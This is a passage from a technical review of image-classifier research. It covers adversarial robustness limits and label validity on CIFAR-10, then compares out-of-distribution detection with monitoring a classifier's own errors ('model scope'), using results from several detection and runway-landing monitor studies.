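Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that the problem also occurs at 8/255. They trained many CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, and fitted curves that predict robustness from the computing power used. The curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited data of ideal quality. To understand why, they examined the images that had fooled their best network.

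That network had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, so it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. It had mislabelled about 630 of these before the attack. Three members of the research team and the chatbot model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images, choosing from the ten classes. The three people also rated their confidence as high or low, and later labelled the original versions.

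Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network. These images had gained features of another class, such as parts of a bird, a deer or a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

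Removing the invalid images raises the network's score:

7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 79.49%

By the same method, average human accuracy rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. Both figures assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, which nobody showed them. The 90.46% figure is close to the 90% at which the networks' curves level off. This is consistent with the idea that invalid images limit the networks, but the comparison relies on one extrapolation and three people.

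The count of 727 is uncertain. There were only three raters, all from the team that had built the network, and the version of GPT-4 is long out of date. On average, the raters labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly but only about 89% of the originals, so some of the 727 may have been unclear before the attack.

However, the rule for validity is lenient. Suppose an attacked image of a horse looks equally like a horse and a dog, and each of the four raters picks one of the two at random. The chance that at least two choose "horse" is 11/16, or about 69%, so most such images would count as valid.

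The corrected score of 79.49% is also biased in the network's favour, because Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among its failures. If 200 of the 7,371 images it got right were also invalid, removing them would lower the score to 7,171 / 9,073, or 79.0%. The difference is small in this example, but a fair correction would require people to check both groups.

No later study seems to have repeated the count with more people, but there is some informal evidence from CIFAR-100. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a lecture audience saw two images perturbed by at most 8/255, one of them a house altered so that the network would classify it as a road. The audience chose the attack's target from a short list of classes both times. Two selected images can't show how common the problem is,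 and the short list may have encouraged the wrong answers.

### The current robustness record

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has barely risen since Bartoldson and colleagues' study. Their network ranks first on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place. MeanSparse, a modified version of the same network, is second. It reached 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under a stronger attack, and the leaderboard ranks it by the lower figure. But *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the higher figure and calls MeanSparse the most robust model.

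A network outside the leaderboard has done slightly better than either. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues report that a large vision transformer correctly labels 74.97% of images under AutoAttack and 95.76% of unaltered images.

All these scores use the original labels, so some of the missing 25 points may come from attacks that changed the class. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the scores are also upper limits on robustness, because a stronger attack might find more errors. The first problem can make the scores too low and the second can make them too high, and nobody has measured either well enough to say what a corrected record would be.

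### Attacks on robust networks also work on people

The choice of which network to attack could explain why the results of Bartoldson and colleagues may seem to conflict with the common finding that adversarial perturbations hardly affect people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) computed perturbations against an ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained versions. They showed people the altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each. The 119 participants chose from nine kinds of animal, such as dog, frog and insect.

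Gaziv and colleagues measured perturbations by straight-line distance and tested sizes up to 50, focusing on 30 and below. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people can still recognize an object when random noise of size 30 is added.

With perturbations of size 30 against one of the robust networks, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. Perturbations of the same size against the ordinary network had very little effect. The researchers also tried to steer people towards a chosen class and succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the chosen class, with the same limit on the total change, had almost no effect. Steering worked about as well on photographs from other sources, and 70% of the time when the starting image was random noise.

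The brief viewing time doesn't explain these results, since varying it between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, people labelled the images at their own pace and still made many mistakes.

However, a perturbation of size 30 is larger than the CIFAR-10 bound. Gaziv and colleagues' images have 150,528 pixel values, so spreading the change evenly would move each value by about 20 of its 255 levels. Moving every value by 8 levels gives a distance of about 12. People also typically needed about twice the perturbation that the networks did for the same effect.

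In benchmarks, attacks are computed against each network separately, so the difference between ordinary and robust networks matters. Faint patterns that mean nothing to people are enough to make an ordinary network fail, but an attack on a robust network has to change something more like the object itself. The original labels could therefore become less reliable as networks become more robust. However, Gaziv and colleagues didn't find a steady trend, since perturbations against the most heavily trained network disrupted people's answers less than those against a moderately trained one.

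Robustness also doesn't show that a network divides images into classes as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagree. They used a search to adjust the inputs to an image generator until, for example, one classifier confidently labeled the image a lion and the other labeled it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes with no time limit, and ten people judged each image.

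Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority answer of other participants agreed with them at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because the two in each pair gave different answers and a person could agree with only one, but the result does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. An attack on a robust network can therefore change what people see even though people and the network often disagree about unusual images.

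### Smaller bounds and better distances

The simplest reply is to choose a smaller bound. If ε is well below ε*(x) for every test image, the class can't change. But ε*(x) depends on the oracle, so finding it requires people to judge altered images. Comparing test images with one another isn't enough, because people can change their minds about an altered digit's class before it matches a real digit of another class.

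Some researchers want smaller bounds for a different reason. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people could usually tell that an image had been attacked once the change reached 4/255, and did so over 80% of the time at 8/255. The paper suggests that attacks this noticeable are not fully successful. Requiring attacks to go unnoticed is reasonable if an attacker needs to avoid a human operator's attention. But people can notice a change without seeing a different class, and most of the CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 apparently still show their original object.

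A smaller bound also leaves out large changes that don't affect the class, such as stickers on a stop sign. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large perturbations that leave a label unchanged and calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes helps against them. Tramèr and colleagues found that even small training bounds increase invariance errors, which suggests that a smaller bound would reduce the trade-off but not remove it.

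Another option is to still test the size of the change, but measure it with a perceptual distance, which is designed to match how people rate changes. It could rate the pineapple as a larger change than the noise. By the lemma, getting every case right would mean solving the classification problem. A perceptual distance computed by a network may also make errors, and an attacker can search for images that cause them.

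Testers can also drop the limit on the size of the change and have people label the altered images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) did this for an attack that covers photographs with geometric patterns of increasing opacity. Six people labelled 25 images at each opacity level, choosing from ten classes without a time limit, and were over 93% correct at every level. This is good evidence that the original labels still applied to these images, but testers would have to repeat the check for any other attack or setting.

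### Training with an oracle and removing invalid images

Changing the test doesn't help a network that has already learned from wrong labels. Adversarial training teaches the network to give each attacked image its original label. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looked like either a horse or a dog after it was attacked during training. Training on that image with the label "horse" teaches the network to ignore features that people use to recognize dogs.

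Oracle-aligned training is meant to avoid this by bringing the network's answers closer to an oracle's. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) introduced the method to make networks robust to changes that people can see but that don't alter the class. The paper's larger network ranks 39th on RobustBench, with a robust accuracy of 58.04%. This score doesn't show whether the method achieves its main aim, because the leaderboard uses a bound of 8/255 and keeps every original label.

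Tramèr and colleagues tried a simpler remedy on MNIST. During training, they rotated and shifted the digits slightly before each attack, which makes it harder for a network to rely on features that work only for neatly centred digits. These networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained at large bounds still did worse than an undefended network.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. This is the most direct way to correct the score, but it is hard to apply to a public leaderboard. AutoAttack computes new images for every network, so a photograph that becomes invalid when one network is attacked may stay valid when another is. A single list of 727 photographs would therefore not work for all networks, and checking each network's images separately would take a lot of human labour. Raters would also need the option to answer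 that an image shows none of the classes, or more than one. Otherwise some ambiguous images would remain in the test because enough raters happened to guess the original label.

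## Defining the boundary by what the classifier gets right

People who rely on a classifier usually care more about whether it labels an image correctly than about where the image came from. Guérin and colleagues propose to draw the boundary between the images a classifier labels correctly and those it gets wrong. They argue that researchers took up OOD detection as a substitute for catching errors, assuming that a network correctly labels images like those in its training set. They see no need for the substitute, because anyone with labelled images can count the errors directly.

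### Model scope

For a classifier f and a label oracle Ω, the model scope is the set of images that f labels correctly:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect monitor accepts the images in this set and rejects all others:

m_f*(x) = 0 (accept) if x is in D_f, and 1 (reject) if it is not

Guérin and colleagues call the task of imitating this monitor "out-of-model-scope detection". An image of a new class is always out of scope, because f has no correct label for it. A brightened photograph of a cat is in scope if f still classifies it as a cat, and a clear test photograph of a frog is out of scope if f classifies it as a ship.

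Judged by the classifier's results, a perfect OOD detector would be wrong about both the cat and the frog. It would reject the cat for its brightness, although the classifier labeled it correctly, and accept the frog as an ordinary test image, although the classifier mislabeled it.

### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Suppose a test set contains the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a copy of each at brightness factor 2. If factor 2 counts as OOD, a perfect detector accepts all the originals and rejects all the copies. At the accuracies Guérin and colleagues measured, their ResNet-34 mislabels 630 originals and 1,960 copies. The detector therefore rejects 1,960 of the 2,590 mislabelled images, or 76%, but it also rejects the 8,040 copies that the network labelled correctly.

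The table repeats the calculation with other sets of 10,000 images in place of the copies.

| Images added to the originals | Errors in total | Errors caught | Correct answers discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness factor 2 | 2,590 | 1,960 (76%) | 8,040 |
| Brightness factor 3 | 5,110 | 4,480 (88%) | 5,520 |
| Brightness factor 4 | 6,840 | 6,210 (91%) | 3,790 |
| New classes | 10,630 | 10,000 (94%) | 0 |

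In every row, the OOD detector accepts the same 630 misclassified images because they are among the original test images. A perfect monitor for the model scope would reject them too. At factor 2, it would also accept 17,410 images, while the OOD detector accepts only 10,000.

The percentages depend on the mix of images as well as on the detector. If we added only 100 images of new classes to the 10,000 originals, a perfect OOD detector would catch 100 of 730 errors, or 14%.

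### The experiment with 27 OOD datasets

Guérin and colleagues did the same with a wider range of images. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained adversarial attacks. Testing each pair on a DenseNet and a ResNet gave 54 test cases. The team could simulate a perfect OOD detector because they knew which set each image came from.

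Across the 18 cases with new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors, though these cases should suit it best because the classifier gets every OOD image wrong. It caught a smaller share of errors on altered images and adversarial attacks, where it also discarded many correct answers.

The 93% reflects the classifiers and the test sets more than how useful OOD detection is in practice. With equal numbers of ID and new-class images, a classifier that is 92.5% accurate on the ID images would produce that figure. In a system that rarely meets new classes, a perfect OOD detector would catch a much smaller share of the classifier's errors.

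The team then ranked six real detectors by how well they recognized OOD images and again by how well they caught errors, and the rankings differed. One detector, Outside-the-Box, draws a box around the features of the training images and rejects whatever falls outside. It clearly caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out in the same way at catching OOD images. A developer who chose a detector from OOD results alone could therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

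Aiming to catch errors also changes which training images a monitor should be fitted to. Developers usually use all of them, including those that the network gets wrong. The ResNet-34 mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images, and Guérin and colleagues saw that such images tend to lie far from the rest of their class, which stretches the boxes. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejected images that were really errors stayed at about 68%.

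### Accept-all and reject-all as special cases

Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, proposed nearly the same definition in 2023 under the name model-specific OOD detection. They give each test image x with label y a target z:

z = +1 (accept) if f(x) = y

z = −1 (reject) if f(x) ≠ y

Here y is the dataset's label, whereas Guérin and colleagues use an oracle's answer. The detector's task is to predict z from its score.

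Averly and Chao use this definition to explain the dispute over altered images of known classes, which some researchers leave out of their tests, some reject and some accept. Each convention gives the right targets for one kind of classifier:

| Convention for altered images | When it agrees with the model-specific targets |
|---|---|
| Leave out | The classifier labels every ID image correctly, and altered images never occur |
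| Reject | The classifier labels every ID image correctly and every altered image wrongly |
| Accept | The classifier labels every ID image and every altered image correctly |

Real classifiers fit none of the rows. For the ResNet-34 at brightness factor 2, accepting all the copies would include 1,960 wrong answers, and rejecting them all would discard 8,040 correct ones.

The definition settles what a detector should do with each image, but building one that does it is another matter.

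### What existing detectors catch

Averly and Chao tested five detectors on six ImageNet classifiers. They used eight datasets of new classes and four of known classes in an unfamiliar form, such as sketches. They set each score threshold so the detector accepted 95% of the ordinary ImageNet images that the classifier labelled correctly. The table shows the percentage of images accepted for a ResNet-50. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of known classes. The textures and wildlife images show new classes.

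| Detector | Errors on ImageNet | Correct answers on ImageNet-R | Errors on ImageNet-R | Textures | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 61.7 | 85.8 | 34.2 | 45.1 | 29.6 |
| Largest logit | 70.7 | 51.0 | 5.0 | 36.3 | 26.8 |
| Energy | 74.9 | 46.4 | 4.2 | 37.8 | 32.5 |
| ViM | 78.7 | 47.5 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 55.5 |
| GradNorm (uses gradients) | 89.6 | 86.0 | 64.1 | 29.3 | 23.7 |

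An ideal detector would have a high number in the "correct answers" column and low numbers everywhere else. The maximum softmax probability, the oldest and simplest of the five detectors, accepted the fewest errors on ordinary ImageNet images for all six classifiers. But it still accepted 61.7% of the ResNet-50's errors. The ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of ImageNet images correctly, and using this detector to reject 13% of all images would raise its accuracy on the rest to only 83%.

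Of the five detectors, ViM was the best on textures and the worst on wildlife, and none was the best on all the new classes. On ImageNet-R, ViM and energy rejected nearly all the images the classifier got wrong, but they also rejected more than half of those it got right. They seem to have reacted to the unfamiliar style. Someone who wanted to reject all renditions would count the rejection of correctly classified images as a success.

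Part of the softmax score's poor reputation as an OOD detector comes from the usual way of setting the threshold. Researchers normally require a detector to accept 95% of all ID images, including those that the classifier gets wrong. Misclassified images tend to have low softmax scores, so the threshold has to be low, and the detector accepts more images of new classes. With that threshold, the softmax score accepted 52.8% of the wildlife images. It accepted 29.6% when Averly and Chao instead set the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID images.

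In their study of ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues found that counting misclassified images as images to reject can reverse the ranking of two detectors. They compared the softmax score with the largest logit over 13 networks. The largest logit was slightly better at separating ImageNet images from new classes, with an AUROC of 80.5% against 79.8%. The softmax score was better, at 86.9% against 84.1%, when wrongly labelled ImageNet images also counted as images to reject. The two detectors ranked images of new classes almost identically. The largest logit gained its lead by giving higher scores to ImageNet images that the network got wrong, which is the opposite of what a safety monitor should do.

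Averly and Chao also report that errors on unfamiliar images are easier to detect when the classifier is more accurate on such images. If so, developers wouldn't have to choose between a classifier that generalizes well and one whose errors a monitor can catch. But they measure detection with the F1 score, which tends to rise with accuracy even if the detector is no better at catching errors. A detector that accepts every image catches no errors, yet its F1 score is 2a/(1 + a) when the accuracy is a, or 39% at an accuracy of 24% and 84% at 72%.

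The share of errors accepted is better evidence, but it is mixed. On ImageNet-R, a monitor using the softmax score accepted 48.2% of the errors made by a ResNet-18 with 33.1% accuracy, 19.0% of those made by a vision transformer with 44.0% accuracy, and 61.7% of those made by a version of CLIP with 60.6% accuracy. A more accurate classifier makes fewer errors, but a monitor doesn't always catch a larger share of them.

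### Detecting errors under shift since 2023

Newer detectors have improved little on the softmax score at detecting a classifier's errors. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared 20 detectors on five ImageNet networks. Each network was tested on 77 datasets: 75 from ImageNet-C, one for each combination of corruption type and severity, plus ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs. On a vision transformer, the softmax score separated correct answers from errors with an average AUROC of 0.854. A detector based on the distance to the nearest training images reached 0.494, no better than guessing.

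Shin and Kim explain that distances between features mostly reflect how clearly an image belongs to one class rather than another, which the softmax score already captures. Their detector, CANARY, is meant to capture what that score misses, so it removes the main directions in which the training features vary. It then measures the distance between what remains of an image's features and what remains for correctly labelled training images of the predicted class, and combines this distance with the softmax score.

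CANARY matched or beat the softmax score's AUROC in 379 of 385 cases, and in the other six it was lower by at most 0.0002. The average AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on the vision transformer and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on EfficientNet-B4, where the softmax score had been weakest. CANARY still fails to flag an image that looks typical of the wrong class. The tests contained only known classes, so they don't show how well CANARY rejects new ones.

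*ShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar result on ordinary images. Scores based on confidence ranked errors at least as well as scores that also used feature distance, and they let a system accept at least as many images with a statistical guarantee on its error rate. The experiments did not include distribution shift. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites careful evaluations in which elaborate scores rarely beat softmax baselines at finding errors. It also cites a benchmark of medical images under distribution shift in which no score was best in every setting.

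### Images without a clear label

Guérin and colleagues call their definition unambiguous, and it does remove the need to choose a brightness factor at which images become OOD. But the formula contains the true class, Ω(x), and people disagree about the true class of a heavily altered image.

If a photograph is so bright that people can see nothing in it, the network might still give its original class. The image is then in scope if that class still counts as correct, but out of scope if a class is correct only when people can see it in the image.

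The formula and the experiment also assign labels differently. The oracle Ω gives identical files the same class, but in the experiment each altered image kept the label of its original, so identical files could have different labels. This hardly matters at brightness factor 3, where few files are likely to be identical, but it matters for images that have lost their content.

Ordinary photographs of two known objects are also a problem for this definition. If the dataset labels only one of the objects and the classifier names the other, the image counts as out of scope.

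Outside classification, the definition needs a threshold again. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that what counts as a failure is less obvious when a program predicts a number or a position. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a program that draws a box around the runway in pictures taken during landing. They counted a prediction as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes cover. Most applications use 50%, which would have put more images in scope.

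Guérin and the other researchers on that team now describe the model scope as purely theoretical, because nobody knows the true answer for every possible image. Developers can still compute which images in a labelled test set are in scope, but once the model is in use, a monitor can only estimate whether an image is.

### Correct answers by luck

A classifier can label an image correctly by chance. Suppose someone turns 10,000 photographs completely black, 1,000 from each of ten classes, and a classifier guesses a class at random for each. If the images keep their original labels, the classifier is right about 1,000 times, and this definition counts those images as in scope. A sensible monitor would reject all 10,000, and a tester would count about 1,000 of those rejections as false alarms.

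Some correct answers may also be lucky guesses when the corruption is less extreme. Suppose that a network guesses evenly among ten classes whenever it doesn't recognize an image, like the viewers who had to choose from a list. At brightness factor 4, the ResNet-34's accuracy of 37.9% would mean that it recognized 31.0% of the images and guessed another 6.9% correctly, so nearly one in five of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. At factor 2, lucky guesses would account for only 2.2 of the 80.4 percentage points. These figures are rough because a network that doesn't recognize an image may still rule out some classes.

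An operator who accepts images that the classifier can only guess at will soon accept a wrong answer, even though a lucky guess does no harm when it is right. One remedy is to judge a monitor by the chance that each answer is correct, and to accept an image when that chance is above a limit based on how much harm an error would do. On the black images the chance is 10%, so it is right to reject them all. But nobody can observe this chance for a single image, so a tester has to estimate it from a group of similar images and decide which images are similar enough to include.

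*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "out of model scope", but defines it by what happens inside the network. An image is in scope if the network has detected the features its task depends on, whether or not its answer is right, so an image it gets right by a lucky guess would be out of scope.

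Their network locates the corners of a runway. They broke down its internal features into 512 recurring patterns. They treated a pattern as relevant to the task if it appeared about equally often in images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite pictures, and as style if it appeared mainly in some of the sources. A simple detector that checked for 34 of the patterns, 78% of them relevant by this rule, reached an AUROC of 0.96.

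The test was easy, though, because the images to reject were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame. The result shows that the detector can identify images where the runway is missing, but Valentin and colleagues didn't test whether it also catches wrong answers about a visible runway.

### A boundary that moves with the classifier

ImageNet-A shows how much the model scope depends on the classifier. Its makers collected photographs that a ResNet-50 had labelled wrongly with high confidence, so all of them are out of scope for that network. In Averly and Chao's tests, a vision transformer classified 20.8% of them correctly, and a large version of CLIP classified 70.7% correctly.

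Retraining can also move the boundary without changing the accuracy, even if the training and test images stay the same. If a network misclassifies 630 images in the CIFAR-10 test set and a retrained version misclassifies 630 different ones, 1,260 images cross the boundary.

A safety monitor needs this boundary to change with the classifier, because it has to catch the current classifier's errors. But "out of distribution" is supposed to describe how an image relates to the training data, so it is odd for the boundary to depend on the classifier. A benchmark also can't come with a fixed list of images to reject. Testers have to run each new classifier on the labelled images to make a new list, which takes little computation, and developers have to check that the monitor's score threshold still works.

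Comparing monitors across classifiers takes more care, because classifiers differ in which errors they make and how many. Shin and Kim use a measure that corrects for accuracy. Suppose a monitor ranks four images from most to least trusted, and the classifier is wrong only about the second. The error rate among accepted images is 0% if the system accepts only the first image, 50% if it accepts the first two, 33% if it accepts three and 25% if it accepts all four, for an average of 27%. A perfect ranking would put the misclassified image last, for an average of 6%. The monitor's excess is the difference, 21 percentage points. CANARY reduced the excess of the softmax score from 8.75 to 7.80 points on EfficientNet-B4, but only from 5.82 to 5.78 on the vision transformer.

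### The case for keeping the original question

Li and colleagues agree that current detectors don't reliably identify images from other distributions. Unlike Guérin and colleagues, they still want to detect these images, but with different methods, because neither unusual features nor an uncertain label shows that an image comes from another distribution.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet photographs from new-class images by their features, to show that features can lack the necessary information. They gave it examples of both, which ordinary detectors never get. Even with features from a very large vision transformer trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better.

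Useful information can also get lost among irrelevant features. When the team kept only the feature directions that best revealed a particular set of OOD images, the AUROC of a distance-based detector rose by more than 10 points on average. But for one network, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector much worse at recognizing images of textures and wildlife as OOD. A developer who doesn't know what kind of OOD images to expect can't choose the right directions in advance.

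Detectors based on uncertainty fail in other ways. Many ID photographs in ImageNet show objects from several classes, which makes their labels uncertain. Logit-based detectors separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about OOD pictures of striped textures as about ordinary photographs. Across 14 networks, logit-based detectors that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.

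Only some of these failures count against the model scope. Rejecting a photograph with several objects is a mistake if the aim is to find images from another source, but it may be the right decision if the aim is to catch the classifier's errors and it has picked the wrong object. A confident label for a striped texture is a failure under either aim. If a network trained without dogs represents them almost exactly as it represents cats, the monitor also fails under both aims, because it accepts an image of a new class with a wrong label. Redefining the task doesn't fix this failure, because the network never learned the information needed to tell the two animals apart.

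Li and colleagues also examined some popular remedies, including training a network to be uncertain about a set of outside images. This helped a CIFAR-10 network detect most sets of new classes, but its accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than 10%. By the standard of model scope, this is a serious drawback, because many images that the network used to label correctly are now out of scope.

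Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". The team trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but it misclassified hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an image comes from another distribution, which would address the original question directly. But they also point out that this probability depends on what the other distribution looks like, which nobody knows in many applications.

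### Which question a user needs answered

Someone about to act on a single label needs to know whether it is right. If a car's classifier recognizes a pedestrian in a blurred image, rejecting the image because of the blur could make the car less safe. Li and colleagues similarly argue that many users would prefer a correct answer to a warning when an image is noisy or a scan comes from another hospital.

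A perfect monitor for the model scope is a poor way to collect images of new classes, which a developer needs to add those classes to the next version. In the earlier example with 10,000 test images and 100 images of new classes, it would reject 730 images, and the developer would have to find the 100 among 630 ordinary mistakes. Yang and colleagues cite data collection and continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use, as reasons to keep studying new-class detection separately.

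A safety engineer may need to know whether the evidence from earlier tests still applies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes how OOD detection can trigger retraining of the classifier and the detector, and a revision of the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. If a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, the classifier may get the first 20 scans right, but its accuracy on scans from the old machine no longer shows how often it will be right. The engineer can decide whether the earlier evidence applies to a whole batch of scans, which is easier than judging each one.

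A change of source can matter even when every answer is correct. Dario and colleagues' runway detector is meant for clear daylight without fog or rain. If it correctly detects a runway in fog, the image is in the model scope but outside the conditions the developers designed the system for.

For this reason, Dario and colleagues treat the two kinds of monitoring as complementary, whereas the 2022 paper argued for evaluating monitors by errors alone. They used one monitor of each kind. The input monitor uses only the image and rejects it if its brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images. The network monitor uses values from just before the network's output and rejects an image if they lie outside the range typical of correct detections.

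They tested both on 2,212 synthetic landing images and on copies corrupted at three levels of severity. Every figure in the table is a percentage of all images in the set.

| Images | Wrong without a monitor | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: correct answers rejected | Network monitor: errors caught | Network monitor: correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
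| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1 | 42.1 | 57.9 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| Frosted-glass blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Fog, strong | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

The input monitor rejected every image with medium defocus blur, so it caught all the errors but also discarded the 57.9% of images in which the network had found the runway. The network monitor discarded far fewer correct answers but caught less than a quarter of the errors. Under strong noise, it caught about one error in seventeen. It checks values that the network computes, and the noise distorts those too.

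Dario and colleagues consider the input monitor's many rejections acceptable because such corruptions are rare. A better reason for fog is that the system isn't meant to operate in it. But the input monitor isn't a dependable safeguard, since it caught only 6.0 of the 38.6 points of error under medium frosted-glass blur.

On the uncorrupted images, the team combined both monitors with a third that checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the planned range. Together the three caught 48% of the errors but also rejected 39% of the images that the network got right. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reject so many good images are not yet ready for safety-critical use.
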